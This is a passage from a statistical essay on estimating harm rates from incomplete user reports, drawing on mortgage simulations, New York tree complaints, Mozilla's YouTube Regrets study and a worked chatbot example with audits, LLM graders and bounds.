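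Dai and colleagues chose a threshold of 2 by assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. Under that assumption alone, a flag proves only that the group's harm rate is above zero. To conclude that young men faced a higher risk than average, one also has to assume a limit on how many more reports they file per case.

### Mortgage applicants with simulated reports

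The second test used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders. The researchers counted a rejection as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Nobody had reported these rejections to a database, so they simulated three patterns of reporting among rejected applicants. In the first, the likelihood of reporting rose from 10% for applicants in the worst financial position to 90% for those in the best. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, the likelihood fell from 90% for those in the worst position to 10% for those in the best, so most people with a valid complaint stayed silent.

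The researchers divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed to flag its first group, and how that group's true harm rate compared with the average. Each figure is an average over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who reports most | Reports needed, threshold 1.2 | Harm relative to average | Reports needed, threshold 1.8 | Harm relative to average |
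|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(With a threshold of 1.8 and the first pattern of reporting, one of the 100 orderings produced no flag within 40,000 reports.)

The betting test found groups whose harm rate was actually higher under all three patterns, although the groups it flagged were less severely harmed when reporting was less reliable. A faster, approximate test did worse. With a threshold of 1.6 and the least reliable pattern, it flagged a group after 271 reports on average, but that group's harm rate was only 5% above average. An operator could not tell this from the reports, because the group really was over-represented among them.

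The harm rate here is also per applicant, not per financially healthy applicant. Even if lenders rejected healthy applicants at the same rate in every group, a group with a larger share of healthy applicants would have a higher harm rate.

### Estimating reporting rates from repeat reports

All these conclusions depend on how much reporting differs between groups. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) estimates this without knowing how many incidents occurred, using the fact that several people may report the same incident, such as a fallen tree.

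The method treats reports of an existing incident as arriving at random at a steady rate $\lambda$. The first report proves that the incident exists but cannot be used to measure the rate, because incidents with no reports never enter the data. The analyst therefore starts counting after the first report and stops when an inspector or repair crew responds, or after a fixed maximum period. If incident $i$ receives $M_i$ further reports in $d_i$ days, the estimated rate is

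$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Suppose 100 incidents attract 50 further reports over a combined 1,000 days. The reporting rate $\lambda$ is then 0.05 a day, so the first report arrives after 20 days on average. The chance that an incident lasting $T$ days is reported at least once is $1-e^{-\lambda T}$, or 78% for 30 days and 22% for five.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. Inspectors had followed up 63% of the requests and noted which ones concerned the same problem. The inspected requests covered 98,994 incidents, averaging 1.41 reports each. The researchers removed faulty records and any repeat calls they could identify as coming from the same person, which left 81,638 incidents to analyse. They let the reporting rate vary with the type of problem, the tree's condition and the location.

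| Problem | Average delay before first report, Manhattan | Average delay before first report, Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People in Manhattan reported comparable problems about twice as fast as people in Queens, and the gap between some neighbourhoods was threefold. Manhattan had fewer reports per incident (1.12, compared with 1.31 in Queens), which makes its reporting look slower. But inspectors reached the typical incident in 2.25 days in Manhattan and 5.5 days in Queens, so people in Manhattan had less time to file repeat reports.

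A tropical storm in August 2020 let the researchers check the predicted delays, because it gave many incidents a known starting time. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method can therefore compare kinds of incident or neighbourhoods, but it is poor at predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

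### Why private conversations do not allow it

Repeat reports are informative only if they come from independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues say that their method does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. A chatbot conversation usually has one witness, the user. The user's second complaint would not be independent of the first, so $M_i$ is zero for such conversations, whether users report 1% of harmful answers or 90%. Liu and colleagues prove that, without repeat reports, their data are not enough to separate the rate at which incidents occur from the rate at which people report them.

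Even the New York data had this problem to some extent. The best-fitting model treated about 66% of incidents as ones that could get only one report, for example because someone wanted a tree pruned for their own benefit. Repeat reports provide no direct evidence about how readily people report these incidents.

Some AI harms have several witnesses. Pedestrians can separately report a delivery robot that blocks a pavement, and many people can report the same deepfake video. News articles about the same AI incident are less useful as separate reports, because journalists follow one another's stories. Treating a faulty model update as one incident with millions of witnesses would not help either. Complaints about the update might show how quickly users report that kind of fault, but not how many conversations it harmed. Users who complain on social media have also often seen other people's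 complaints.

For harms with a single witness, an analyst needs an outside check on reporting rates. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million government inspections, leaving out inspections that complaints had probably prompted. Richer, denser and better-educated neighbourhoods complained more than others with equally bad conditions. In place of inspections, a chatbot company could audit a random sample of each group's conversations to estimate the probability that a harm is reported, then divide the group's report count by that probability.

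### Mozilla's study of YouTube recommendations

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) say they know of no public system in mainstream use that collects and aggregates individual reports about a particular AI system. They cite an earlier Mozilla project as a positive example because its statistics made it harder to dismiss complaints about YouTube's recommendation algorithm as isolated cases.

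For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them flag any video they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them submitted 3,362 reports. The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, including the 96% of volunteers who never reported anything. This gave Mozilla a denominator, which most collections of user reports lack, so it could calculate regrets per 10,000 videos watched.

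Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing in the denominator 56 days after installation or their last report, assuming they had stopped using the extension. A longer period would have lowered the rate. Mozilla also excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, when the next most active had filed 65.

Mozilla emphasised that 71% of regretted videos came from YouTube's recommendations. YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time, so the 71% figure alone is not evidence against the algorithm. The difference in reporting rates is better evidence. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos and 9.6 of every 10,000 they had found by searching. Hackett (2021), in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, considered the difference unsurprising, since people are less likely to regret a video they looked for.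 He also criticised the small sample and the loose definition of regret.

YouTube also questioned the definition and said it could not check the results because Mozilla had not shared the full data, according to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform’s own policies, study finds* (2021). Mozilla had left the term open so that people could describe the full range of bad experiences. Research assistants reviewed a third of the reports and judged that about 12% of the videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended.

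YouTube also said that recommendations of "borderline" content accounted for well under 1% of viewing. This does not contradict Mozilla's figure of 13.9 in 10,000, which is 0.14%.

### The language gap

Mozilla's comparison of languages depends most on different groups being equally likely to report a harmful video. In countries where English is the main language, volunteers reported 11.0 of every 10,000 videos (95% interval 10.4 to 11.7). Volunteers elsewhere reported 17.5 (16.8 to 18.3). Mozilla concluded that "non-English speakers are hit the hardest". But it classified volunteers by the country they connected from, so a Spanish speaker in the United States counted toward the rate for English-speaking countries.

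The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals are too narrow, because they are about as wide as they would be if every report were independent, and some volunteers filed dozens. But even if this clustering made the variances five times as large, the gap would still be more than five standard errors.

A difference in reporting could explain it much more easily. If volunteers outside English-speaking countries were 59% more willing to flag a video they regretted, the two groups could have had bad experiences equally often. New Yorkers in different boroughs differed by more than that in how quickly they reported similar tree problems. Mozilla acknowledged that cultural differences in reporting might contribute, but still took the data as a sign that YouTube had a bigger problem in languages other than English. Mozilla could not audit a random sample of what volunteers had watched because,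 to protect their privacy, the extension counted the videos they did not report without recording which videos they were.

Another of Mozilla's comparisons is less vulnerable to this bias. Among the videos that research assistants judged unsuitable, 36% of those in other languages concerned the pandemic, compared with 14% of those in English. Suppose that the probability of reporting is a group's general willingness to report, $a_h$, multiplied by a factor for the type of harm, $c_k$. If $N_h$ is the group's exposure and $\mu_{hk}$ its rate of harm $k$, the expected number of reports is $N_h\,\mu_{hk}\,a_h\,c_k$. Dividing reports of one type of harm by reports of another within the same group gives

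$$\frac{N_h\,\mu_{h1}\,a_h\,c_1}{N_h\,\mu_{h2}\,a_h\,c_2}=\frac{\mu_{h1}}{\mu_{h2}}\times\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

Exposure and general willingness to report both cancel, and the remaining factor $c_1/c_2$ cancels in a comparison between two groups. In Mozilla's figures, the ratio of pandemic videos to other unsuitable videos was about 3.5 times as high in other languages as in English. This estimate is based on only about 140 videos, and it would be too high if speakers of other languages were especially inclined to report pandemic videos. It also describes only the mix of unsuitable videos, so it could be correct even if English speakers saw more of them overall.

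## A worked estimate: when correcting for under-reporting pays

Analysts who have only reports and usage totals can still estimate a harm rate if they know how likely users in each group are to report a harm. The example below uses invented numbers to show how to correct for under-reporting, and how accurate the reporting probabilities must be for the correction to improve the estimate.

Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations in a year. Suppose also that harm is more common in languages other than English, but users of those languages report it far less often.

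| | English | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Harmful conversations | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 0.1% | 0.73% |
| Expected reports | 120 | 12 | 132 |

The analyst can see only the numbers of conversations and reports. English has almost seven times as many reports per conversation as the other languages, although its true harm rate is a third of theirs.

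### Why post-stratification does not help

These reports are case-only data, so the harm rate among them is 100% whatever the weights. As with the news-based databases, bringing in exposure does not help, because each group's conversations cancel:

$$0.6\times\frac{120}{6{,}000{,}000}+0.4\times\frac{12}{4{,}000{,}000}=\frac{132}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.00132\%$$

The result is the same as without weighting, and less than a hundredth of the true rate.

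The weights do change the estimate when the target is a different mix of conversations, but they can move it in the wrong direction. If other languages grew to half of all conversations, the true harm rate would rise from 0.18% to 0.20%. The reweighted estimate would fall from 0.00132% to 0.00115%, because it would give more weight to users of other languages, who seldom report harm.

*On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* describes post-stratification as estimating each group's chance of entering the sample by dividing the number of people sampled from the group by the group's total population. For harm reports, that population is all the harmful conversations in the group, so the analyst would need to already know the number they are trying to find.

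### Dividing by the reporting probability

The analyst needs the reporting probability from somewhere else. If $r_h$ is the number of reports in group $h$ and $\pi_h$ its reporting probability, the estimated number of harms is

$$\hat D=\sum_h\frac{r_h}{\pi_h}=\frac{120}{0.02}+\frac{12}{0.001}=6{,}000+12{,}000=18{,}000$$

Each English report stands for 50 harmful conversations, and each report in another language stands for 1,000.

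To find the variance, one needs a model of how reports arise. In a common one, which Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, describe, harms follow a Poisson distribution and each has the same independent chance of a report. The number of reports then also follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Treating the reporting probabilities as exact,

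$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D)\approx\sum_h\frac{r_h}{\pi_h^2}=\frac{120}{0.02^2}+\frac{12}{0.001^2}=300{,}000+12{,}000{,}000$$

The standard error is the square root of this sum, about 3,500 harms, or a fifth of the total. The 12 reports in other languages are 9% of all reports but contribute 98% of the variance.

The calculation also assumes that every report is genuine. If one in a million harmless conversations led to a false report, there would be about six false reports in English and four in other languages. The false English reports would add about 300 harms to the estimate, and the others about 4,000. It would therefore make sense for the company to check the conversation behind every report from a group that seldom reports.

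### How wrong the assumed probability can be

Suppose the analyst knows that English speakers report 2% of harms but has to guess the figure for everyone else. The simplest guess is the same 2%. The estimate then centres on 132/0.02 = 6,600, little more than a third of the true number. Its standard error is only about 570, but its RMSE, which includes bias, is about 11,400.

The table shows what happens with other guesses. The true value is 0.1%.

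| Assumed reporting probability, other languages | Average estimate | Standard error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,600 | 570 | 11,400 |
| 0.3% | 10,000 | 1,300 | 8,100 |
| 0.2% | 12,000 | 1,800 | 6,300 |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.05% | 30,000 | 7,000 | 13,900 |
| 0.03% | 46,000 | 11,600 | 30,300 |

A guess that is three times too high still produces less error than using 2% for both groups, but a guess that is three times too low (0.033%) produces more than twice as much error as using 2%. This is because the analyst divides by the guess, so a low guess inflates both the estimate and its standard error. Any guess between about 0.056% and 2% does better than using 2% for both groups.

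An analyst seldom knows whether a guessed reporting probability is too high or too low. Suppose the two are equally likely and the guess is off by the same factor either way. If that factor is 2, the RMSE over both possibilities is about 10,800, slightly lower than the 11,400 without separate reporting probabilities. If the factor is 3, the RMSE is about 19,400, or 1.7 times as large as without them. In this example, separate reporting probabilities therefore reduce the error only if the analyst knows the uncertain one to within about a factor of two.

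Mean squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which favours high guesses at the reporting probability and therefore low estimates of harm. A regulator who thinks missing harms is worse than overstating them has reason to accept a larger RMSE to reduce the risk of an underestimate.

### How well researchers know reporting rates

Stoner and colleagues corrected tuberculosis counts in Brazil under much better conditions. Brazil requires cases to be reported, and the World Health Organization had used separate studies to estimate that the system detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. From these figures, Stoner and colleagues allowed the typical region's reporting probability to lie roughly between 70% and 96%. Corrected counts at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of only 1.4.

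Even so, they warn that a badly wrong assumption about the overall reporting rate would make the corrected counts inaccurate. In their simulations, the 95% intervals often missed the true counts when the analyst was confident in a reporting rate far from the real one. Adding some places with complete counts reduced the uncertainty more than placing more confidence in the assumed rate did.

The chatbot company cannot detect the mistake from the counts alone. According to *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021), separating how often events are reported from how often they occur is extremely hard without other information, such as variables related to each. The company has only one count per language group, so it has no such information.

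Side effects of medicines may be a closer parallel to AI harms, because doctors and patients often choose whether to report them. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report 5% to 10% of these reactions, and adds that the share may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions. A range of 5% to 10% would be narrow enough for the chatbot example, but reporting rates for individual reactions vary much more. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a Canadian study found reports for 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian hospital, staff reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. The two studies covered different conditions and reporting systems, but an analyst who used one figure for the other setting would be wrong by a factor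 of 18.

There is less evidence on reporting probabilities for AI. Mengesha and colleagues expect that individual chatbot answers are unlikely to enter an incident database unless physical harm follows. If the reporting probability for other languages were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the company would expect 1.2 reports a year and would receive none in about 30% of years. In such years, the formula would estimate zero harms in those languages, with a standard error of zero.

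*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) is probably the nearest published attempt at such a correction for AI incidents. OWASP is a security organisation that ranks the main risks of software built on language models. Lambros and Wilson had language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories or mark them as irrelevant. They then adjusted each category's count for precision (the share of incidents the models put in the category that belonged there) and recall (the share of the category's incidents that the models found).

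Lambros and Wilson could not measure recall for 16 of the 20 categories of incidents from a database of AI harms. For those 16, they assumed a recall of about 1%, with a 95% range of 0.03% to 3.6%. Dividing a count by the two ends of that range gives results more than 100 times apart. Partly for this reason, most of the 90% intervals for a category's rank spanned at least ten places out of 20. The correction also applies only to incidents that had reached a public database, and they acknowledge that it cannot account for those that nobody reported.

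### A random audit of the same precision

The chatbot company could avoid the question of who reports by checking a random sample of conversations. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3,507 harms in ten million conversations, or 0.0351 percentage points. With perfect grading, an audit would match it with

$$n=\frac{0.0018\times0.9982}{0.000351^2}\approx14{,}600$$

conversations, about 26 of them harmful. So even if the analyst knows both reporting probabilities exactly, the year's 132 reports are only as informative as 26 harms from a random sample. If the analyst wrongly applies 2% to both groups, an audit of about 1,400 conversations would be as accurate.

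Adding the reports to the audit would hardly help. The company could count the 132 reported harms as certain and use the audit only to estimate the rest, but that would leave 17,868 of the 18,000 harms to estimate.

An audit can be smaller if the company has some idea where harm is likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses to estimate the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An existing model scores the risk of each item, and the system samples risky items more often. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In production, the risk-based sampling raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold.

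In a simulation with 10,000 labels, the method narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Achieving the same width without it would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels. With an equally informative risk score, the chatbot audit would need about 4,300 conversations instead of 14,600. But the most aggressive version of the sampling produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the recommended version's, because a few low-risk items received very large weights.

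Pinterest sets the selection probabilities itself, so these weights avoid the problem that affects harm reports. In the simulations, a worse risk score widened the intervals but caused almost no bias. Dobi and colleagues also found that the prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a reason to doubt that reports alone would track changes in the harm rate.

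### Mistakes by the grader

A company that audits thousands of conversations will probably use a language model to grade them. If the grader flags a share $s$ of harmful conversations and a share $f$ of harmless ones, and the true harm rate is $\mu$, the measured rate centres on

$$\mu_{\text{measured}}=s\,\mu+f\,(1-\mu)$$

Suppose the grader catches every harm but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The measured rate is then 0.18% + 0.0998%, or about 0.28%, which is 55% too high. This would overstate the number of harms by about 10,000, nearly as large as the error from applying the 2% reporting probability to everyone. If the grader also missed a tenth of the harms, the measured rate would still be 45% too high.

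For rare harms, false positives therefore matter much more than a moderate number of misses, and overall agreement between the grader and humans does not show whether there are too many false positives. In Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, the grader's severity ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. But if the grader wrongly found severe potential for distorting reality in 0.038% of conversations, false positives would make up half of the measured rate of 0.076%.

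An analyst who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve the equation for $\mu$:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\hat\mu_{\text{measured}}-f}{s-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders and add the uncertainty that comes from estimating $s$ and $f$ on a limited number of human-checked cases. If humans check $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful cases, and the grader assesses $n$ conversations, the variance is approximately

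$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{\mu_{\text{measured}}(1-\mu_{\text{measured}})}{n}+(1-\mu)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\mu^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Machine grading is cheap, so $n$ can be large enough to make the first term almost zero. The second term remains, and it is usually the largest when the harm is rare. If the grader catches every harmful conversation and its true false-positive rate is 0.1%, humans would have to check about 8,100 harmless conversations to reduce the standard error to 0.035 percentage points. That is a little over half of the 14,600 conversations they would have to read without the grader.

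The saving disappears if the grader is slightly worse. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human judgements in the audit. If the grader catches every harm, its false-positive rate must be below roughly the true harm rate. In the chatbot example, a grader that catches 90% of harms would have to flag fewer than about 0.13% of harmless conversations. None of the seven AI graders they tested on comparisons between chatbot answers was accurate enough to beat human judgement alone, though a grader was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

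*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI grader of multi-turn transaction agents detected only about a fifth of known defect patterns. With that recall, a grader with no false positives would flag about five of the 26 harmful conversations in the chatbot audit. Dividing the number flagged by 0.2 would make the estimate right on average, but with only five detections it would be very imprecise.

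In one case that grader flagged nothing. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a reader could not then bound the true rate without independent human data, because the grader's recall might be close to zero. If human checks had established a recall of 20%, zero flags among 14,600 conversations would put the true rate below about 0.1%, by the same $3/n$ rule as in the Ash audit.

### Estimating reporting probabilities from an audit

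At these rates, the company could not estimate a reporting probability by counting how many of the harmful conversations in an audit were reported by users, because there would be too few reports. In an audit of 14,600 conversations, the expected number of reports among the 26 harms is 0.2. To find ten reported harms in languages other than English, the company would have to audit more than three million conversations in those languages.

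Comparing two rates is easier. For two kinds of eye drops, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports of side effects per 10,000 daily doses sold with the side effects that an active surveillance study found per 10,000 doses used. The denominators need to match. If patients never used a quarter of the doses sold, for example, this comparison would underestimate the reporting probability by a quarter.

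The chatbot company could divide each group's number of reports by the number of harms that its audit implies. If $N_h$ is the number of conversations and $\hat\mu_h$ the audited harm rate, the estimated reporting probability is $\hat\pi_h=r_h/(N_h\hat\mu_h)$. But using it to correct the same year's reports gives

$$\frac{r_h}{\hat\pi_h}=r_h\times\frac{N_h\,\hat\mu_h}{r_h}=N_h\,\hat\mu_h$$

The number of reports cancels out, so the "corrected" estimate is just the audit result. The estimated reporting probability is useful only in a period without an audit, and only if reporting has not changed since the last one.

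Suppose the company audits 14,600 conversations this year and applies the resulting probabilities to next year's reports. If $a_h$ is the number of harms that the audit finds in group $h$, and $r_h'$ is next year's number of reports, the squared relative error of the group's estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{r_h'}+\frac{1}{r_h}+\frac{1}{a_h}$$

For languages other than English, the expected counts are 12 reports in each year and about 18 harms in the audit, so the relative error is about 47%. The expected audit count for English is only about nine harms. With English included, the standard error of the total is about 6,100 harms, well above the 3,500 that either exact reporting probabilities or a second audit of the same size would give. Using the earlier audit is still much better than assuming a 2% reporting probability for everyone.

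The analyst could reduce the error further by ignoring language. The audit implies an overall reporting probability of 132/18,000, or 0.73%. Dividing next year's total reports by that figure lowers the standard error to about 4,200 harms, because the estimate depends less on 12 reports.

The overall probability stays at 0.73% only if the mix of harms stays the same. If harms in other languages doubled while English did not change, the company would expect 144 reports, and the pooled estimate would average about 19,600 harms instead of the true 30,000. Using separate probabilities for English and other languages would remove this bias but increase the variance. By these approximations, it would give the lower RMSE only if harms in other languages rose by more than about 80% or fell by more than about a quarter.

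### Bounds

An analyst who cannot settle on one reporting probability can use a range. Leaving aside random variation in the number of reports, the number of harms $D$ must satisfy

$$\sum_h\frac{r_h}{\pi_h^{\max}}\;\le\;D\;\le\;\sum_h\frac{r_h}{\pi_h^{\min}}$$

where $\pi_h^{\max}$ and $\pi_h^{\min}$ are the highest and lowest plausible reporting probabilities. With no assumption about reporting, the chatbot company knows only that there were at least 132 harmful conversations and at most ten million. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends bounds of this general kind for incident databases, following the economist Charles Manski, and notes that they widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

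Suppose the evidence supports a reporting probability between 1% and 4% for English and between 0.03% and 0.3% for other languages.

| | Fewest harms | Most harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,000 | 12,000 | 0.05–0.2% |
| Other languages | 4,000 | 40,000 | 0.1–1% |
| Total | 7,000 | 52,000 | 0.07–0.52% |

Allowing for random variation in the reports widens the range for the overall rate to roughly 0.05–0.75%.

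Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. A regulator who required action at any rate above 0.04% would know whether to act, but one with a threshold of 0.2% would not. The company still couldn't tell which languages were more dangerous, because the two groups' ranges overlap, but that is better than relying on the raw reports, which suggest the wrong answer.

Publishing only a mid-range figure would hide how much the estimate depends on which midpoint is used. For other languages, the midpoint of the reporting probabilities is 0.165%, which implies about 7,300 harms, while the midpoint of the harm estimates is 22,000. Nothing in the reports justifies choosing one figure over the other.

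In this example, the correction stopped improving the estimate when the assumed probability could be wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction. It is therefore better to publish bounds if the highest plausible value is more than about four times the lowest, as it is here for languages other than English. If an audit narrows the range further, a single estimate with a standard error becomes more useful.

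Bounds also fail if the true reporting probability lies outside the assumed range. If speakers of other languages reported only 0.01% of harms, the company would probably receive about one report from them. The range of 0.03% to 0.3% would imply between about 330 and 3,300 harms in those languages, when the true number was 12,000. The company could detect the mistake by auditing 14,600 randomly chosen conversations, because it would find about 18 harmful ones in those languages, compared with about five if the upper bound were correct.
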